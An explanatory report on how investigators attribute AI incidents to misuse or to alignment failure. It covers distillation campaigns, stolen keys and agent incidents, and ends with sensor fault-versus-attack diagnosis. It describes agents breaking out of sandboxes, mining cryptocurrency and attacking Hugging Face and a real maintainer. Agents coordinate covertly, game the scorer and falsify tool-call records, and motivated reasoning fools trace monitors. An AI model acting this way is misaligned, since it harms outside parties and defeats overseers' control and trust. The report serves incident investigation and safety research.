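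The links between accounts differed by company. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation, but details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

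Anthropic has published little of the underlying data. The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 names six companies, including the same three. This supports the attribution, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the AI companies.

The campaigns grew during 2026. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Its figures for three campaigns give very different averages per account:

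| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | One day | Under 860 |
| Zhipu, collecting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Moonshot, passing its customers' requests to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | Under 6 |

An operator might notice 860 exchanges a day from a new account. But any per-account limit low enough to catch Moonshot would also have blocked most of Anthropic's customers, because people send more than six messages in a single chat. Finding such a campaign requires evidence that the accounts are connected.

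Closing the accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. The company now tries to identify the organisation behind a network and act against all its accounts together. This is difficult because many of the accounts belong to resellers with several clients. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so requests from the same account could have come from rival companies. The American agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, because the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across these services.

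### Finding patterns that nobody specified

A classifier can find only the kinds of misuse its designers anticipated. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that finds other patterns without employees reading people's conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones, much as the drift monitors described earlier do with texts. Another model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations and arranges the rest in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

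Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke the rules. Clio shows only groups above a minimum size, which protects privacy but means a lone attacker with an unusual project may never appear in the results. An attacker who disguises a break-in as routine security work may end up in a large group of genuine testers.

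Providers now combine this kind of analysis with other checks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement with three layers. Fast classifiers check inputs and outputs as they arrive, slower and more thorough ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of combined logs look for problems that both have missed. A harmful task split into innocent-looking parts will often get past the fast classifiers, so the periodic reviews matter most for campaigns like the one in 2025.

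According to its 2026 reports, Anthropic has expanded its use of probes to detect the behaviour of the riskiest accounts. It uses other classifiers to detect distillation specifically, and account metadata to find networks of resellers. After investigating an operation, it uses the patterns of behaviour it found to build an automatic detector for similar operations. It may also require accounts that show signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country to verify their owner's identity.

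Outsiders still find some cases. Anthropic began investigating the propaganda in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents of all kinds.

### Does the behaviour follow the account or the model?

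In misuse cases, the aim usually appears in the user's messages. The propagandist told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories, and the stories contained them. By contrast, the instructions for the Vals AI train-fare simulation didn't mention disclosing the mother's illness.

It also helps to check whether the behavior continues when the user switches models. A person with a forbidden aim tends to pursue it with whatever model is available. Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company. An alignment failure should instead stay with the model and appear in the accounts of unrelated users, as the goblins did in ChatGPT.

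The shop could use this comparison if its provider served the old and new versions of the model side by side for a day. Suppose customers who tell the story about the ruined birthday present get a refund 90% of the time from both versions, and everyone else gets one 4% of the time. The surge then comes from what customers write rather than from the update, which points to misuse. If the new version grants refunds to 20% of all customers whatever they write, the problem is in the new version. If the story works 10% of the time on the old version and 90% on the new one, customers are abusing the agent and the update has made this much easier.

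A single record can contain both misuse and an alignment failure. GTG-1002 misused Claude by directing it to break into computers. Claude also exaggerated its findings and reported passwords that turned out not to work, so the operators had to check its results. GTG-1002 did not want these false reports, and by the definition used here they were an alignment failure.

### Stolen keys and missing instructions

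Misuse can be recorded under the account of a customer who had no part in it. Programs access a provider's models with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. All of this activity appears in the provider's records as the legitimate customer's. That customer may think one of its own AI agents has started hacking.

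The customer can compare the provider's bill with its own software's logs. If the bill lists 10,000 requests and the logs show only 6,000, the other 4,000 probably came from someone else or from customer software that does not keep logs. Requests from new network addresses would make theft more likely. The comparison won't help if the thief works through the customer's own application, because both records will include the thief's requests.

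The person who wrote a message may also be unaware of the misuse. Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company. The engineer's questions were genuine, so reading that conversation would not reveal Moonshot's purpose.

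Sometimes the record contains no harmful instruction because the operator gave it elsewhere. GTG-1002 gave its instances of Claude tasks without telling them the purpose. A different group, probably based in Changsha, ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect military documents and other public material. Its search for software weaknesses continued while its members were away. The log of such a session might contain no message from a person, and an investigator who had only that log could conclude that the agent had acted on its own. The instructions might be in a saved file, in the program that started the session, or in a conversation from weeks earlier. They could also have come from a document that the agent read, which Dehghantanha calls indirect prompt injection. The provider may have the earlier conversation, but it would normally need the operator's computers to examine the program.

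## How do investigators establish that an AI agent acted on its own?

An investigator has to connect the harmful action to the agent and then look for anyone who could have told the agent to take it, because the instruction may be stored outside the agent's log.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how they faced this problem while training ROME, a language model that writes and runs code. ROME practised tasks in sandboxes (computing environments meant to be isolated from other systems), and the training software rewarded successful attempts. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of rule violations by the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network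 or a break-in from outside.

But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alarms with its records of ROME's tool calls. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with attempts in which ROME was running code, and the logs of those attempts showed that ROME had started the actions that produced it. ROME had opened a route around the network's protections and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been asked to do these things and did not need to do them to complete its tasks.

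### How strong is a match in time?

Suppose a server runs code for a single agent 10% of the time. If the server sets off ten unrelated alarms, the chance that all ten fall within those periods by coincidence is one in ten billion. But if the server hosts 50 such agents, at least one of them is running code 99.5% of the time. There would then be about a 95% chance that all ten alarms matched some agent's activity, even if an intruder had caused every one.

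On a busy server, the investigator therefore also needs the content of the tool calls. If an agent's code contacted an outside address and the firewall recorded traffic to that address in the same second, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Alibaba's team could read the code that ROME had run.

It is harder to show that nobody deliberately caused ROME's behaviour. A file in one of the tasks might have contained hidden instructions, or someone might have poisoned the data from an earlier stage of training. The team considers the behaviour a side effect of reward-based training but describes no experiment that tests this explanation. The team therefore has stronger evidence that ROME took these actions than it has for why ROME took them.

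All this happened during training, but an operator can use the same method on a deployed agent, since firewalls and tools produce the same records in both cases. The operator needs synchronised clocks and a log that includes each tool call's arguments.

### Early alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and it ran the test in sandboxes that were supposed to keep the agents off the open internet. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

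According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplied their software packages. An internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May, along with forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines on a network to see which services answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They had identified the right actor, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert probably looked less serious because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to attack something.

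Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought the package service down, and OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert the next day. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points it had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet.

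After these repairs, OpenAI launched new agents with the same training, and they looked for another security hole. The repairs would have suited an ordinary break-in, where closing the hole keeps the intruder out. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or how important it was. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

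### An attacker without a name

Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. It uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry, and it discovered the break-in by correlating several signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack, using many short-lived sandboxes.

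*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. That is roughly 160 actions an hour for four and a half days. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but the agents could quickly replace a failed approach.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log, which took hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines.

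The analysis showed what the agents had done, but not whose they were. Hugging Face wrote that the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open one without restrictions. Both suggestions imply misuse by a person, and the company reported the attack to the police. This was a reasonable assumption, because a criminal's agents could have taken the same 17,600 actions, and a victim's telemetry normally contains an intruder's actions but not the instructions behind them.

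### How the two companies found the connection

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It asked as a customer and did not yet suspect its own agents.

Two days later, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual calls to the system that manages identities and permissions. The calls came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This attack had not contributed to the one on Hugging Face, and at first nothing seemed to link them. While investigating it, OpenAI found an account on an outside service where agents had been storing files, including credentials for Hugging Face.

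On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

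The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. An unrelated attacker would be much less likely to use the same storage account and also leave traces of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have made this comparison from its own records alone.

### Did anyone tell the agents to do it?

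The AI safety group METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, to OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' original instructions limited them to a specified weakness in a specified program, and nobody had asked them to attack the company.

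Many agents received instructions from other agents. In a random sample of 30, nine had at some point taken on work that came from a single coordinating agent. An investigator who had only the log of one of these agents would see outside commands entering its input and might reasonably diagnose prompt injection by an attacker. METR avoided this mistake by tracing messages back to the agents that had written them.

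The team also tested whether its records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated from the results that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

More seriously, the agents had falsified some of their own tool-call records, in about 7% of the transcripts. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this technique and no successful attempt to erase past records, but it could not rule out better-hidden changes. An investigator who relies on tool-call records, as Alibaba's team did, should therefore compare them with a log that the agent cannot reach, such as one kept by a separate firewall.

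### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

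The log of actions could not have settled this disagreement, because an agent that downloads private files about earlier tests might be looking for solutions or for clues about the scorer. METR could tell which because the agents discussed their plans on the board and in their reasoning traces.

OpenAI also found statistical evidence that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

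OpenAI then reviewed the model's training and found cases in which agents had earned rewards by copying a hidden answer or using parts of the system they were not supposed to touch. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The evidence fits an alignment failure, because the training had rewarded similar behaviour and nobody had attacked the model.

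This last part of the diagnosis comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reports that METR believes an independent investigation should also cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded this question. OpenAI also chose which dates METR could investigate and could redact non-public information, although METR says the report notes every important redaction.

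METR's findings also depend heavily on AI. METR could not have read all the transcripts in six days, so it delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and one invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

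### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminological study of these and similar incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only that its reasoning trace contained the claim. Anthropic's first account of its own incidents was less careful about this distinction.

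Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. In their reasoning traces, the models regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

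In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. By then it had also found a fourth incident, in transcripts that its first search, which covered about 141,000, had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The wrong setting was still a benign fault, and the attacks would not have happened without it. But Anthropic now thought the models had also been reckless and interpreted evidence in a biased way.

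In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a fictional company. It published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of these firms to enter that firm's database.

To test Mythos 5's judgement, researchers showed separate copies of the model individual tool results from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgement after only about 1% of its actions. This difference alone does not prove bias, because Mythos 5 had been told at the start that there was no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt the signs.

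Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions are harder to excuse. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time. By its 250th action, this had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

The investigators also ran a replay test in which they added signs that the target was real. If Mythos 5 was attacking only because it thought the target was simulated, these signs should have made it stop. When they were added just before it committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without them. An explicit statement that the server was on the public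 internet did stop it from publishing the package there, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

So the belief in a simulation probably had some effect, but far less than the July explanation implied. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped on its own after realising that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour in the original log may just have been luck.

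### Mythos 5 and the real maintainer

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is a cleaner test of the July explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a wrong setting cannot explain the connection. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents using Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer rejected the code.

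In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the evidence supported this description and whether the description explained the attack. The researchers used compaction, in which a model summarises its earlier work when a transcript becomes too long and then continues from the summary. They took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its tool calls without contacting the internet.

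They also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer. When given about four of the 16 clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking even when given all 16.

| Change to the record | What Mythos 5 then did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: signs that the internet was real, before the decision to publish the package | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, as it did without them |
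| Anthropic: explicit statement that the server was on the public internet | Never published the package there |
| Anthropic: reminder of the permitted targets as the latest message | Stopped at once in 90% of runs |
| Anthropic: the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped at once in 40% of runs |
| Järviniemi and colleagues: 16 clarifications in the summary | Continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs |
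| Järviniemi and colleagues: the same, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs |

These rates are rough because each condition had only 25 runs. Attacks in all 25 runs are consistent with a true rate as low as about 86%, and attacks in 3 of 25 are consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 31%.

One explicit sentence stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, while 16 clarifications had no visible effect in the institute's. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic placed its sentence in the latest tool result, and its test with the scope reminder shows how quickly an instruction can lose its influence. The institute's clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still listed further attacks on the maintainer among the next steps. Mythos 5 may have followed this plan and given little weight to the rest of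 the summary.

The reasons that Mythos 5 gave are further evidence of bias. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign of simulation in 90% of its answers, although human programmers use such files too. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had released the model that June. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real, but all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue.

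Lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern well, because less capable Anthropic models made these arguments less often. New evidence doesn't explain it either. Mythos 5 became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated as the attack went on, but a second model reviewed the tool results and found that they pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs. It found that they pointed towards a link in only one run.

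Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it read the evidence with a bias towards the conclusion that would let it finish its task. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that led to completed tasks, whether or not it was sound. They could not check this because they had no access to the training records. Anthropic, which had access, found no single root cause in its own search.

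### Was it only this model and this test?

The institute also wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an agent could attack people outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside that scope in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% of runs or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The behaviour appeared in several models from two companies, at very different rates.

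It is unclear whether the newer Claude models are really safer, because they were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently towards a real person.

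A weakness of replaying any incident in a simulated environment is that a capable model may detect that it is no longer in the original situation, even if the investigator reproduces the files and messages. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replayed incident for this reason.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

In the Hugging Face case, agents described the attack in their reasoning traces as outside their task and wrote about deceiving the scorer. METR thinks they may have assumed the scorer would not read their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. Such admissions are fairly strong evidence, because an agent with an innocent purpose would have little reason to write them. In this case, they also matched the agents' messages and actions.

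An innocent explanation in a trace is weaker evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks an honest mistake and biased reasoning are equally likely, and that a model would call the internet a simulation in 95% of cases if it were honestly mistaken and in 90% if its reasoning were biased. Finding that claim in the trace raises the probability of an honest mistake only from 50% to about 51%. Models also make the claim when it is false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models reasoned about being in a simulation in the company's real internal traffic.

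A trace can be misleading without any intention to deceive. It is text that the model generates on the way to an answer, and it may leave out some of what influenced the result. In the institute's reruns of the incident, possible harm came up in only 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model.

Training can make reasoning traces less reliable. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experiments in which penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. If a developer penalises every mention of cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but still cheat.

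A model's answers may also depend on the stated audience. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answer to a follow-up question was a private note, the answer acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. Investigators therefore have reason to ask the same question in several ways. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, but found only weak signs that its statements differed from its internal state, and one of the tools Anthropic used can invent explanations.

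Some investigators see only a summary of the agent's reasoning trace, and the summary can introduce errors. In the institute's reruns, 15% to 45% of the transcripts with summarised reasoning, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. The researchers think these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries. If so, an investigator who took them for the agent's own words would wrongly conclude that the agent had objected to the attack and then carried on.

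Biased reasoning can also mislead an automatic monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read reasoning traces after the event. These monitors caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, which they missed because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen handled all the incidents reliably.

Järviniemi and colleagues warn that if biased reasoning becomes more common, future models' traces may describe harmful actions as useful and harmless, which could make monitoring even harder. It is also unclear how to verify traces, since they come from the model under investigation, but the researchers call them crucial to understanding the institute's incident. Without the traces, investigators could still have linked ROME's network traffic to its tool calls. They would have had much more trouble finding out why 700 agents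 sought access to Hugging Face, especially if the agents had not also left messages for each other.

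## What can sensor data show, and when does it mislead?

When an AI system controls or monitors a vehicle, a water plant or a power grid, its monitoring data includes sensor readings, which should be consistent with the laws of physics. If pumps are filling a tank at a known rate, the operator can calculate the expected water level and compare it with the level sensor's reading. The operator can do this without relying on anything the AI writes about itself, but the check's reliability depends on who can alter the readings.

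### Checking three sensors against a model

Suppose a water plant has a tank with three level sensors, each with a typical error of 1 cm. The plant collects their readings in a list, *z*. Engineers call the quantity they want to know the state, *x*, which here is the true water level. A matrix, *H*, gives the readings that perfect sensors would produce for any state. All three sensors measure the level directly, so *H* is just a column of three ones. If *e* stands for the sensors' errors, the model is

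z = Hx + e

The plant then calculates the estimate, *x̂*, that fits the readings best. For equally accurate sensors, this is their average. The general formula is *x̂* = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where the matrix *W* gives more weight to more accurate sensors. Multiplying the estimate by *H* gives the predicted readings, and the residual, *r*, is the difference between the actual readings and the predicted ones:

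r = z − Hx̂

| Situation | Readings (cm) | Estimate | Residuals | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors work | 200.5, 199.6, 200.2 | 200.1 | 0.4, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Sensor 3 reads 6 cm too high | 200.5, 199.6, 206.2 | 202.1 | −1.6, −2.5, 4.1 | 25.62 |
| Sensors 1 and 2 read 6 cm too high | 206.5, 205.6, 200.2 | 204.1 | 2.4, 1.5, −3.9 | 23.22 |
| All three read 6 cm too high | 206.5, 205.6, 206.2 | 206.1 | 0.4, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.42 |

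The plant checks whether a residual is improbably large by dividing each entry by the typical error and adding up the squares. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, where *m* is the number of readings and *n* the number of unknown quantities. Here *m* − *n* is 2, and the sum exceeds 9.21 by chance in 1% of checks. When sensor 3 reads 6 cm too high, the sum is 25.62. A sum at least that large would occur by chance about once in 370,000 checks.

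Sensor 3 also has the largest residual, so the plant knows which sensor to inspect. This method can fail when several sensors are wrong together. If sensors 1 and 2 both read 6 cm too high, the estimate is closer to their readings than to sensor 3's, so sensor 3 has the largest residual even though it is the only correct one. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) describes the same problem with related errors in power grids.

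The threshold also depends on assumptions about the errors. According to *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the conventional test for power grids had a false positive rate of 22% when the errors were correlated. Calibrating the threshold on normal data from the same conditions kept the rate near its target.

### Faulty sensor, spoofed sensor or bad decision?

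Suppose an AI controller operates a tank's inlet valve and is meant to close it when the level rises above 240 cm. One night the tank overflows.

A sensor may have failed, or an attacker may have sent false readings, which engineers call spoofing. Failures tend to take familiar forms, such as a reading that freezes or drifts a little further every day. Spoofed readings can take any form, including a jump that no real tank could make, but a careful attacker can imitate a drifting sensor. In either case, the controller may have received a reading of 180 cm and left the valve open, which was the right command for that level.

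If the sensors correctly read 245 cm and the controller opened the valve anyway, the decision was wrong. The plant can run a replay test, giving the controller the same readings again. If it opens the valve again, the cause is probably in the controller or its settings, but this could still be an alignment failure or a benign fault. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of such systems, calls it a control-semantic fault when the software's interpretation differs from the physical facts, for example when the controller treats the distance from the sensor down to the water as the water's depth.

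| Cause | Do the readings agree? | Form of the error | Command, given the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Usually one disagrees with the rest | Usually fits a known type of failure | Right |
| Spoofed sensor | One or more disagree, or none if the attacker changes them all consistently | Any, including an imitation of a failure | Right |
| Bad decision by the controller | Yes, and they match the real level | None | Wrong |

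The valve may also have stuck despite a correct command, so the plant needs a record of the valve's position. Spoofing alters the controller's inputs rather than its training data, so it counts as data poisoning only if the controller later trains on the false readings.

Physical readings alone are often not enough to tell a fault from an attack. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares three copies of each measurement in systems that manage solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. One copy comes from the device, one from the network packet that carried the measurement, and one from the control software's log. In the first example, all three copies matched but the value was abnormal, which pointed to a fault. In the second, the value in the packet and the log was 24% higher than at the device, so somebody had probably changed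 it in transit. In a third, all three copies were normal, but the value later went wrong inside the control software because an attacker had corrupted the software's memory.

The method can fail when a fault and an attack occur together. In one constructed case, a real fault produced an abnormal value, and an attacker then changed the packet by about 4%. The copies no longer matched, so the analyst blamed the attack and missed the fault. The opposite mistake should also be possible. If an attacker tampers with the device itself, all the copies will match and the attack will look like a fault. The evidence for the method is five worked examples, which are too few to estimate how often it would be right.

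Such combined cases are a known problem in control theory. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) warns that faults and attacks can mask each other, and that looking for them separately can lead to misdiagnosis. Xue, Zhao and Ding (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, add that the wrong repair may increase the damage. In the tank example, recalibrating a sensor that an attacker is spoofing would not remove the attacker and might also make the sensor's true readings wrong.

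### How accurate are classifiers?

Researchers have also trained classifiers to separate faults from attacks. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such classifiers on a detailed simulation of a small grid with solar panels and a battery. The training data covered normal operation, 11 electrical faults and six attacks, such as false GPS signals. The two best classifiers, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a neural network, both reached 99.88% accuracy.

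On a continuous six-second stream, where a classifier gave no answer if its confidence was below 60%, the random forest answered only 48.7% of the time and the neural network 98.8%. The neural network correctly identified 99.7% of the anomalous samples it classified, but these results cover only five events, three faults and two attacks. It also took about 60 milliseconds to respond, and the equipment that disconnects a faulty line has to act within 50.

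The 99.88% is probably too optimistic for another reason. The training recording contained one half-second example of each fault or attack, sampled 4,800 times a second, and the researchers randomly split the samples between the training and test sets. Most test samples were therefore recorded within a fraction of a millisecond of a training sample.

Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, measured how much this kind of split can matter. They used a public dataset from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 78,368 records of attacks and natural events from a grid testbed. They scored classifiers by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a classifier can't do well by ignoring the rarer class. A class's F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

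With a random split, the researchers' best classifier scored 0.905, but 45.8% of the test records had a near-copy in the training set. When they kept whole recordings out of training, the same type of classifier scored 0.594, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. Most of the drop came from natural events. The classifier now labelled more than half of them as attacks, although the main purpose of the task is to tell the two apart.

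The size of the effect depends on the data. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, found a smaller drop on another dataset, from 0.96 to 0.88, when they trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Even 0.88 may be too high, because the dataset contains a separate recording for each type of attack, so a classifier can learn to recognise the recording session instead of the attack.

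### Weaknesses of SWaT

Many studies of water systems use SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a dataset from a small six-stage treatment plant built for experiments. It has 51 channels of sensor and equipment data, covering seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The labels distinguish attacks from normal operation, so a good score on SWaT does not show that a detector can tell an attack from a fault.

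Some of the labels are also wrong or incomplete. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found one attack whose times didn't match the official list, and another whose stated cause matched none of the channels. One attack lasted 598 minutes and the others less than 30 minutes each, so the long one must account for more than a third of all attack time. A detector that catches this one attack gets credit for all of that time.

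Point adjustment, a common scoring rule, makes the scores even less informative. It counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. Suppose each attack lasts ten minutes and attacks make up 12% of the time, the share that *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) lists for SWaT. A detector that flags 1% of seconds at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one second of each attack, so it gets an F1 score of about 0.96. Without point adjustment, it gets about 0.02.

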